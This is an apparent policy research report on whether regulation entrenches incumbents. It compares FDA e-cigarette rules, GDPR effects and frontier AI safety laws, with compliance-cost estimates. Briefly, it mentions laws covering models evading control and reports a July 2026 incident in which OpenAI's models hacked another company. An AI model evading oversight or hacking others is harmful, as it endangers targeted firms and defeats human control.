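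Very few applicants succeeded. By early 2026 the FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarettes, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Tax Foundation counts five authorized brands, including Juul and Vuse, which belongs to Reynolds's parent company, BAT. Another is NJOY, a former challenger that Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, bought in 2023, about a year after NJOY's first authorization. The FDA says most applications failed because they lacked the necessary scientific data, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Tobacco Chief Highlights Progress, Challenges in Product Reviews and Enforcement* (2026).

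A much smaller company, Glas, won authorization in May 2026 for the first e-cigarette flavors other than tobacco and menthol. The FDA had previously required such flavors to help smokers significantly more than tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes did, and Perrone reports that Glas's fruit flavors had not. The agency accepted them because Glas had found a new way to address the problem behind the rule, teenage use. Each device stays locked until the user proves their age, which made such use unlikely.

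If the authorization requirement had worked as intended, the authorized companies would now have nearly the whole market. Store sales show something different:

| Period | Top five brands' share of dollar sales (%) | Top ten brands' share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2023 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| July–September 2024 | 73.0 | 81.9 |
| January–March 2026 | 72.0 | 79.9 |

The figures come from the CDC Foundation's *Monthly E-Cigarette Sales Data Brief*, the *National E-Cigarette Sales Data Brief* and NAQC, an association of telephone services that help smokers quit. Sales are concentrated, but the leading brands in early 2026 included Geek Bar Pulse, Breeze Smoke and Foger Switch Pro, none of which has FDA authorization. The combined share of Vuse, Juul and NJOY fell from 68.3% of sales in 2022 to 57.5% in 2024. Store data like these usually omit vape shops and online sellers, where small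 brands are probably more common, so sales are likely less concentrated in the whole market than in the table.

Enforcement against unauthorized e-cigarettes has been weak. GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026) reports that more than 6,000 e-cigarette products were on sale in June 2024, most of them unauthorized. The Justice Department took 88 enforcement actions in four years, and 50 of those were additions of a seller to a list of companies breaking the rules. In *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* (2026), former senator Burr argues for faster authorization and puts the illicit share of e-cigarettes at 86%.

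The FDA's early crackdown on flavors covered prefilled cartridges but not disposables, which helped flavored disposables grow, though they would probably have been popular under any rules. *E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type, and Top-Selling Brands* shows disposables rising from 24.7% of unit sales in January 2020 to 51.8% in December 2022. The companies that lost the most were small American manufacturers that wanted to sell legally but could not get permission.

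Large tobacco companies now have mixed feelings about the FDA's review system, because enforcement removes unauthorized rivals but slow reviews delay the companies' own new products. BAT told investors in its *HY 2026 Annoucement* (2026) that it was well placed to benefit from enforcement and new FDA guidance. According to NACS's *Altria Sues FDA Over Tobacco Product Review Process* (2026), Altria sued the FDA in September 2026 to force an overhaul of the review process because the agency misses its 180-day legal deadline.

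The rules may also loosen. In August 2026 a federal appeals court overturned FDA denials of flavored vaping products, holding that the agency had imposed its test for flavors without the public consultation that the law requires. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the denials covered more than 1.2 million products.

### When did a rule consolidate the industry?

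The strongest effects came from rules that made companies provide expensive evidence about each new product before selling it. Clinical trial requirements took away much of small drug companies' research productivity, and the e-cigarette rule drove most small manufacturers' products out of the legal market. Toy testing also added a cost for each product, but a much lower one, and there is little evidence that it changed the industry's structure.

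A shortage of agency staff put small firms at a disadvantage, separately from the cost of compliance. In 1906 a meatpacker without an inspector could not sell across state lines, and in 2021 an e-cigarette maker at the back of the queue risked having to withdraw its products. In both cases the agency had too few staff to serve everyone and gave priority to the largest firms. Hiring more staff or letting companies keep selling until the agency reached a decision would have solved this problem, but exempting small firms from fees or paperwork would not have.

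Relief worked best when it reduced the particular cost that kept small firms out. Congress exempted small toymakers from some tests and let generic drug makers rely on trials that another company had already run. Both changes left the safety standards in place. The FDA planned similar relief for e-cigarettes through shared research, but small manufacturers needed it before the application deadline.

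Barriers to entry protected incumbents only when regulators enforced them. The FDA kept many law-abiding challengers out of the e-cigarette market, but unauthorized imports still took sales from the incumbents. Something similar could happen in AI if a rule stopped American challengers from releasing models but people could still download foreign open-weight ones.

Large companies' positions on a rule did not reliably show whether they would benefit from it. Drug companies resisted a law that probably helped the biggest ones, and the parent company of Philip Morris USA is suing over a system that Philip Morris helped create. Meatpackers opposed the first version of the 1906 inspection bill and praised the final one, so their lobbying over the details is more informative than their general support for inspection.

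Whether consolidation lasted depended largely on technology. Trucks weakened the Chicago packers even though federal inspection continued, and disposable devices let new brands overtake established ones within a few years. Established drug companies kept their advantage longer because every new medicine had to pass the same expensive trials, whatever technology produced it.

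## What did Europe's privacy law do to small technology firms?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is the best-measured case of a broad rule on digital companies. It took effect on May 25, 2018, two years after adoption, and economists could see which suppliers thousands of websites used just before and after that date.

The law restricts how organizations collect, store and share personal data, including the cookies and internet addresses that websites use to recognize visitors. Companies need a legal basis for using such data, often the person's consent. They must also keep it secure, report breaches, and correct or delete it on request. The law applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The economist Jiménez Hernández estimates that it affects more than 20 million firms and notes that it sets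 no minimum company size. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with €2 million in revenue could in theory be fined ten times its revenue.

### Websites dropped smaller suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors receive visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites. Their software loaded each site's page 14 times between May and December 2018, posing as a visitor in France, and recorded every vendor the page contacted.

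The average website used 14.5 vendors just before the law took effect and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15%. Almost all vendors lost customers, but small ones lost a larger share of theirs. Concentration among vendors rose by 17%, from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, calculated from each vendor's share of all links between websites and vendors. The table shows how concentration changed in the four largest categories.

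| Type of vendor | Change in index after one week (%) | Change by end of 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +17.3 | +0.6 |
| Advertising | +25.3 | +6.3 |
| Hosting | +2.3 | −1.5 |
| Audience measurement | +5.8 | −0.2 |
| Social media | +3.8 | −3.6 |

An index of 171 is very low, partly because it counts Google's advertising, analytics and hosting services as separate vendors. Together, Google's services had 28.8% of the links before the law and 31.9% a week after. Squaring those shares gives about 830 and 1,020 points, so an index that counted Google as one company would have risen by roughly 190 points instead of 25. Facebook's share also rose, from 3.4% to 3.6%. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by 6%, so the law did not favor larger vendors in general.

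Google's market share grew as the market shrank, even though its advertising platform fell from 62.8% of the websites before the law to 57.2% a week later.

### Why did websites keep Google?

In compliance-cost models, a rule hurts small firms by raising their costs. Under Europe's privacy law, however, customers' choices concentrated the market, which could have happened even if compliance had cost every vendor the same.

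Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020), in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, explain the legal reason. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for what a vendor does with its visitors' data, even if the website can't control it. A website that can't inspect its vendors can reduce its risk by using fewer of them and choosing companies with the resources to deal with legal problems.

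Johnson and colleagues looked at websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one. These websites kept Google 98.9% of the time. In equivalent cases among social media vendors, websites kept Facebook 87.2% of the time. Websites kept them even though neither company had joined the industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent choices, which made both more trouble to use.

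Visitors' consent choices probably had little effect on concentration, which rose by 17.8% among websites with a known consent tool and by 16.8% among the rest. Some economists had expected consent requests to favor large companies, because people more readily agree to share data with companies they know. The law's focus on personal data mattered more than consent, as concentration rose by 19% among vendors likely to handle such data and by 6% among the others.

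This doesn't prove that websites considered Google safer, because large vendors may simply have had better products, as Johnson and colleagues point out. If a website thinks each vendor adds $1,000 a year in legal risk, it will keep a vendor that brings in $50,000 and drop one that brings in $800, even if both are equally careful with data. The law would then concentrate the market by leading websites to drop the vendors that bring in less than the risk they add.

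### How long did the effect last?

By the end of 2018, the average website was using as many vendors as before the law, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. But *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the published version of the study, concludes that the law's effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

Only a third of the vendor links that websites cut in the first week came back by December. Most of the later growth came from vendors they had not used before, so websites were not just restoring old suppliers once the paperwork was in order. The industry was expanding, and websites probably also became less afraid of fines. Regulators fined no website vendors in 2018, and in a later survey 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the resources they needed. Among websites with mostly European visitors, those in countries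 with lax regulators returned to their earlier number of vendors by July, while those with the strictest regulators took until the end of the year. Stronger enforcement might therefore have prolonged both the privacy gains and the concentration.

Peukert and colleagues studied more than 110,000 websites over a longer period, from May 2017 to November 2018, which let them account for trends that predated the law. They found that among websites with European audiences, concentration rose by about 3% and Google's share rose by half a percentage point. No other company made a significant gain. Google's share rose in analytics and advertising, where it was already strongest, and fell in video and audio players.

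Half a point is much less than the three points Johnson and colleagues found. Peukert and colleagues averaged over six months, by which time some of the initial reaction had worn off. Their data also came from computers in California, so they would have missed changes that websites made only for European visitors.

Websites with European audiences cut their contacts with vendors by 8.1%, but those with audiences outside Europe also cut theirs, by 2.4%. The law's effect is therefore hard to isolate, because websites it did not cover were also reacting to it. The published version, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), reports that the changes were especially pronounced among less popular websites. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the wider literature and finds mostly, though not universally, harm to firms, but lists the lack of a good comparison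 group among the literature's main problems.

Neither website study had price data, so it is unclear whether Google could charge more. In a rough check of company accounts, Peukert and colleagues found no significant change in Google's advertising revenue in the region that includes Europe, while Facebook's European revenue fell 14%. Entrenchment requires a lasting advantage, and these studies show only that Google gained share quickly and kept some of it for about six months.

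They also end before regulators imposed their largest fines. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, collected 1,730 published fines worth over €3 billion in total. A quarter were below €2,000, and the largest was €1.2 billion, which Facebook's parent company, Meta, received in May 2023. That was roughly 1% of Meta's annual revenue, below the 4% maximum.

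### Did the law destroy a third of all apps?

The most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's effect on small firms comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third, from 2.8 million in late 2017 to 1.9 million a year later, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

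The apps that disappeared had only about 3% of total use, so their loss mattered little to users or to competition. The apps that were never launched could matter much more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. If the law had deterred only bad ideas, the number of successful apps would have fallen much less. Janßen and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and estimate that the benefit users get from apps would eventually fall by about a third.

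The GDPR probably did not cause most of the disappearances. Google had tightened its automated review of apps in 2017 and was removing outdated and copycat ones. More than 100,000 apps vanished from its store on a single day in late March 2018, two months before the law took effect, which looks more like a purge by Google than separate decisions by thousands of developers. The law applied equally to Apple's App Store, which lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters and had already been shrinking. Janßen and colleagues also found no clear difference by location. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU.

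They argue that Google's privacy policy changes came too early or too late to explain the pattern, and that apps requesting sensitive data disappeared at nearly twice the rate of others. But low-quality apps may request more data than they need, so purging them could also produce this difference.

The evidence on new apps is stronger because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But in 2017 Apple had begun rejecting apps built from commercial templates, which would also have reduced the count.

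Developers' own accounts suggest a smaller effect. In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business. The answers covered any app, however minor, so they can't be converted into a share of the market. The survey also did not measure whether the largest app companies gained market share.

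### How much more did small firms pay?

Demirer and colleagues had a better comparison group than most researchers. They used a large cloud-computing provider's records on about 37,000 firms in many industries to compare firms that used only European data centers with similar firms that used only American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than if they had followed the American trend.

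The records did not include the cost of compliance, so Demirer and colleagues inferred it from how firms used data and computing. When data becomes more expensive relative to computing, a firm uses less data for each unit of computing. They estimated how strongly firms responded to ordinary price changes, then calculated what increase in the price of data would explain the drop in data use relative to computing after the law. The increase was 22% on average, about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

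These estimates cover only variable costs. The simple formula treats those costs as no heavier for small firms than for large ones, but small firms paid about twice as much extra per unit of data. Large firms may have better systems for handling deletion requests and securing data. Firms also face fixed costs. Industry surveys estimate total compliance costs at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest organizations, though the samples differ too much for a precise comparison.

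A large increase in the price of data raised production costs only slightly, because firms spend far more on computing, staff and equipment than on storing data. Demirer and colleagues estimate that variable production costs rose by 0.6% in software, 0.2% in other services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Even if the increase for the smallest software firms was a third above their industry's average, it would still be under 1%. The disadvantage for small firms was real but probably too small to force many of them to close.

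The study could understate the harm to new companies. It includes only firms that had used the cloud provider continuously for a year, starting two years before the law took effect, so it leaves out businesses that never started. It also excludes multinationals, the firms most likely to have gained from their competitors' difficulties, and does not count lost innovation.

### Would AI rules have the same effects?

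A bank that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's AI model is in much the same position as a website that uses an advertising vendor. If the law makes the bank responsible for the tool's mistakes, and the bank can't inspect the model, it has a reason to choose a developer with audits, extensive documentation and a large legal department. This effect should be stronger under rules that impose duties on businesses using AI, as parts of the EU AI Act do, than under laws such as California's SB 53, which impose duties only on developers.

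Exempting small developers would not solve this problem. They would avoid the cost of compliance, but their customers would still worry about their own liability, and some might prefer a developer covered by the law because its safety practices are public. Protecting customers from liability when they rely on an independently tested model would address the cause more directly, if small developers could afford the test.

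The GDPR has few exemptions for small firms, so its direct costs are a poor guide to the costs of frontier AI safety laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The extra cost that Demirer and colleagues found for small firms would be more relevant to an AI rule that applied to companies of every size.

Businesses that use AI may also react more slowly than the websites did. A website with 14 vendors can drop one in an afternoon with little disruption. A business that has built its software around one AI model is more likely to wait until it next chooses a supplier to weigh legal risk, so any shift toward the incumbents could take years to appear.

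Legal caution doesn't always favor the biggest supplier. After the GDPR, websites with European audiences moved a small share of their requests to vendors with European web addresses. A similar preference in AI could help a European challenger such as Mistral and hurt Chinese ones. Websites also replaced some vendors' cookies with their own. The closest equivalent in AI is for a business to run an open-weight model on its own computers, which keeps customers' data in-house but may leave the business with no supplier to share the blame if the model fails.

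## Whom do frontier AI safety laws cover, and what do they cost?

The frontier AI laws of California and New York, unlike Europe's privacy law, impose their main duties only above a threshold of revenue, compute or users. The EU's AI Act also has thresholds, but they depend on the compute used to make a model, not on the developer's size.

### Who has to do what?

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates, such as a parent company, together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law's stated aim, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

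A frontier developer below the revenue line has few duties. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision, or a model evading control.

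Large developers, the only ones that face fines, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must summarize their risk assessments with each new model and, about every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by their spending on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill was too broad and vague, and on March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

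Switching the threshold from spending to revenue helps challengers. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) describes the earlier bill as covering companies that spent at least $100 million on training. A start-up funded by investors could have reached that figure before it had any customers. Under the amended law, it can spend billions and still have only the lighter duties, as long as its revenue stays low and no larger company controls it.

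The EU's rules apply based on the computation used to train a model, with no revenue threshold. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations must document them and adopt a copyright policy, and models above 10²⁵ count as posing "systemic risk". Developers of these larger models must also assess and reduce the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that they can show compliance by signing the voluntary code of practice, under which they submit safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

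The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in 2026 but kept the timetable for general-purpose models, the National Law Review reports. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers, including the power to demand access to models, on August 2, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The table compares the three laws, using the amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* from the New York State Senate.

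| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU), general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (operations) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for systemic-risk duties |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for full duties | $500 million for full duties | None |
| Main duties | Safety framework, report with each model, incident reports within 15 days | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus an ownership statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Documentation and copyright policy; above 10²⁵, risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reports |
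| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
| Relief for small firms | Lighter duties and no fines below the revenue line | Same, plus an exemption for academic research at New York universities | Simpler compliance for small firms but no exemption; less documentation for open-source models below 10²⁵ |

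### What does compliance cost?

If a large developer needs a compliance team that costs $3 million a year, that would be about 0.6% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, about Anthropic's annualized revenue in July 2026, it would be less than 0.01%. A start-up below the threshold pays nothing for the large-developer duties.

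The $3 million figure is an assumption, but it is in the range of the most detailed published estimate. In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the EU's rules. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three to five months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality control system. The total came to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶. A developer releasing two of the larger models a year would therefore pay about €2.8 million.

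These costs are close to fixed. The larger model's estimated investment is 33 times the smaller model's, but its compliance cost is about 70% higher, so compliance falls from 1.34% of the investment to 0.07%. The Future Society concluded that the burden was negligible and recommended stricter rules.

Two of its assumptions make compliance look less burdensome for small developers. It counted the full price of buying chips as part of the investment, which came to €234 million for a model at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training such a model costs only tens of millions. If a developer could train one for €50 million, the compliance bill of about €1 million would be 2% of the cost instead of 0.42%. The compliance estimate also assumes that every developer already has a team testing its models for dangerous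 abilities, which a newcomer might have to build.

An opponent of New York's law arrived at an even lower cost estimate. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading AI models to read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours of work needed to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Asking chatbots is a weak method, and Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the costs are uncertain. At the time, the bill also required annual outside audits, which the final law does not.

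The much higher cost estimates for the EU's AI Act concern other parts of the law. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. Germany's statistical office put the cost for a "high-risk" system at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterward, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and their makers are often much smaller than frontier developers.

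None of these estimates is based on what companies have spent. The extra cost may be particularly low for incumbents because, according to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law mostly makes that practice compulsory, while a new competitor has to start from scratch. This resembles the product standard in Salop and Scheffman's theory, which costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

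Newcomers are at less of a disadvantage than it sounds, though, because they can study the incumbents' published frameworks, and SB 53 lets each company decide what to commit to in its own framework. A framework with modest commitments costs little to follow. The remaining burden is legal uncertainty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework.

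### Fees and fines

New York's law requires large developers to fund the office that supervises them, which could matter more to the smaller ones than the paperwork. They must pay in "pro rata shares", but the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives no formula. If the office cost $10 million a year and supervised five companies, equal shares would be $2 million each, or 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. If the state instead set shares in proportion to revenue, a company with 0.5% of the group's revenue would pay $50,000.

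The EU's maximum fine is a larger share of revenue for small developers than for large ones. The maximum is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million applies to any company with less than €500 million in revenue. A developer with €50 million in revenue could in theory be fined 30% of it, while Anthropic's maximum would be about $2 billion, or 3% of its revenue. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, as they usually were under the GDPR, but a start-up's investors may still worry about the worst case.

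The American fines have the opposite weakness. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and a negligible share for the largest developers. Salib reports legal scholar Kevin Frazier's objection that the RAISE bill's original fines, of $10 million to $30 million, might be both too small for large companies and too large for small ones. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, with no fixed minimum, would avoid this problem.

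### Cheaper compute

In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng objected to an earlier use of the 10²⁶ threshold, in President Biden's executive order requiring developers to report on their largest models. Ng argued that computing always gets cheaper, so small companies without big compliance departments would eventually cross the threshold. If the price of compute fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $200 million today would cost $48 million in four years.

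Europe's experience supports Ng. The Future Society counted two models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The European Commission can raise the threshold as technology changes, but until it does, each new developer that crosses it must meet the full systemic-risk duties.

The objection is much weaker against the American laws because of their $500 million revenue threshold. Even if a hundred start-ups could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, those below the threshold would owe only a short report with each model, incident reports and the other light duties. The threshold will also fall in real terms, since neither state adjusts it for inflation. At 3% inflation, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years.

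Thresholds can also miss capable models. Critics raised this problem with SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold, to train V3, which rivaled the leading models when it came out in December 2024. Such gaps help competition, because an efficient challenger may never have to comply, but they weaken a law meant to prevent disasters.

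A legislature could tie the compute threshold to the frontier, for instance by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. This would keep routine models out of coverage as the industry grows, but a developer would not know whether the law applied until it learned how much compute its rivals had used. A model could also drop out of coverage without becoming any safer.

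From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and consider, among other things, whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, but under the final law the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out the law, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

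### Customers and fine-tuners

Another worry is that the duties will reach small companies that build on a large developer's model, many of which fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular task. An early version of the RAISE bill extended to models built on the ones it covered, as Rinehart pointed out, but the amended law has no such provision.

SB 53 is slightly ambiguous about companies that fine-tune someone else's model, because it counts the compute for the original training together with any later fine-tuning. But its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. On the most natural reading, a start-up that downloads a huge open-weight model and fine-tunes it for $50,000 is not a frontier developer. Even if a court disagreed, the start-up would have only the light duties.

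Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that would be more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

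Wilson Sonsini reports that since August 2026 the EU has applied new transparency requirements to businesses that provide or use certain AI systems, whatever the size of the model's developer.

### Would companies stay small to avoid the rules?

The best-known evidence that companies stay small to avoid regulation comes from France, where many labor laws, such as the duty to set up a works council, begin at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster just below the limit and a sharp drop at 50. It estimated that the rules were as costly to firms as a 2.3% tax on labor and that the total loss to the economy was equivalent to 3.4% of GDP. Much of that loss arose because French wages are slow to adjust, and the estimate falls to 1.3% with flexible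 wages.

AI developers are unlikely to cluster in the same way just below $500 million in AI revenue. If a developer keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar it earns, $10 million in extra revenue pays for the $3 million compliance team, so only a company that would otherwise have earned between $500 million and $510 million gains by holding back. A French manufacturer might stay at 49 employees for a decade, but a frontier developer that stopped growing would probably fall too far behind to compete. Splitting the company in two wouldn't keep it below the threshold, because the law adds affiliates' revenue together.

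Lawmakers could still avoid the jump in cost at the $500 million revenue threshold by phasing it in. If a third of the $3 million cost began at $500 million in revenue and the rest at $1.5 billion, the cost would never exceed 0.2% of revenue. SB 53 already gives companies some time to prepare, because the threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that passes $500 million in March 2027 does not become a large developer under the law until January 2028.

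### Will the duties grow?

Ng also warned that reporting requirements tend to become more burdensome over time. The frontier laws became less demanding at first, as SB 1047 gave way to the milder SB 53 and New York amended its newly signed law to cut the fines. Since then, the pressure has mostly been to make them stricter. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that Illinois adopted a similar law in 2026 that also requires outside audits, which supporters had failed to get into the first two laws.

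*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. It also reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded at companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). New York's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements without a new law.

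More duties for large developers would not necessarily entrench the leaders, who would have to obey them too. An extra audit, at The Future Society's figure of about €410,000, would cost a company at the $500 million revenue threshold less than 0.1% of its revenue. A kill-switch requirement could be much harder for some challengers to meet. A company that runs its model on its own computers can turn it off, but a developer of open-weight models can't turn off copies that other people have downloaded.

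Lowering the revenue threshold would threaten small developers more directly. Legislators already wrote in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies might become dangerous enough to require more legislation. An accident involving an exempt company's model would make that legislation much easier to pass. Legislators could limit the harm to small developers by scaling new duties to a company's size and by making new requirements expire unless they vote to renew them.

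### The companies just above the line

Under the American laws, the heaviest relative burden falls on a developer that has just become large. At $500 million in revenue, it must file the same kinds of reports as a company 130 times its size. Salib accepts that any compliance burden hurts small companies more, but argues that few start-ups have nine-figure compute budgets and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. The cost estimates support this argument, since $3 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model and is unlikely on its own to push a viable challenger out of the market.

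Few of the current challengers have revenue near the threshold. Amazon and ByteDance are far above it. Moonshot and DeepSeek are the closest, at about $1 billion a year each. If they trained models large enough for the laws to apply, a $3 million bill would be 0.3% of each company's revenue. California might also struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American assets, so in practice the burden would fall mainly on an American or European company of similar size.

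Europe's rules are heavier for a developer with a large model and few customers. By The Future Society's estimate, a developer with €50 million in revenue and one new model a year just above 10²⁵ operations would spend about 2% of its revenue on compliance. That is more than three times the share that a company at California's revenue threshold would spend on a $3 million team.

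## Do differing US state laws favor large developers?

A $3 million compliance team would deal with one law, but a developer that sells its models across the United States might have to obey many. Opponents of state regulation warn that only large companies could afford to comply with a "patchwork" of state laws. Whether a patchwork would help the largest developers depends on how many state laws bind AI developers, which companies they cover and how much they overlap.

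### How many laws are there?

*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, which urged Congress to override state rules, said that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending in the states in September 2025. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a rebuttal written for the same hearing, found that states had signed 219 of 1,065 such bills into law. But a tracker limited to bills that regulate private companies in general listed only 56, of which 6 had passed. FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025) used a definition broader than the tracker's but narrower than the one behind the 1,065 figure, and counted 210 bills, about 20 of them successful.

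The totals vary so much because most AI laws ask nothing of AI companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorted the 136 laws that states had enacted by that November:

| What the law does | Number of laws |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes or other misuse of AI | 65 |
| Limits the government's own use of AI | 19 |
| Imposes no duties (for example, sets up a study group) | 26 |
| Binds businesses that use AI in a particular field | 15 |
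| Binds makers of companion or health chatbots | 6 |
| Binds businesses that use AI, across many fields | 1 |
| Binds AI developers broadly | 4 |

Of the four broad developer laws, only California's SB 53 is aimed at frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act followed a month later.

By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills, according to FREOPP, a free-market think tank. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. None of those 109 was a full frontier safety law, but Illinois added one on July 6. In late October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having such laws.

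Thierer also objects that some states influence national markets far more than others, so even if states pass few laws, a single strict one in a state too large to abandon could burden every developer.

### The cost of obeying several laws

Suppose that obeying one law costs F, and that a share d of each further law is work that earlier compliance does not cover. Obeying k laws then costs:

F(1 + (k − 1)d)

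Complying with five laws that overlap almost completely (d = 0.1) costs 1.4F, compared with 4.2F for five that differ in most respects (d = 0.8). If F is $3 million, that is $4.2 million or $12.6 million. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.8% or 2.5% of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.02% of its revenue in either case.

The overlap between state laws can affect the cost of compliance more than the number of laws does. Fifty near-identical laws, with d at 0.1, would cost 5.9F, while ten laws with d at 0.8 would cost 8.2F.

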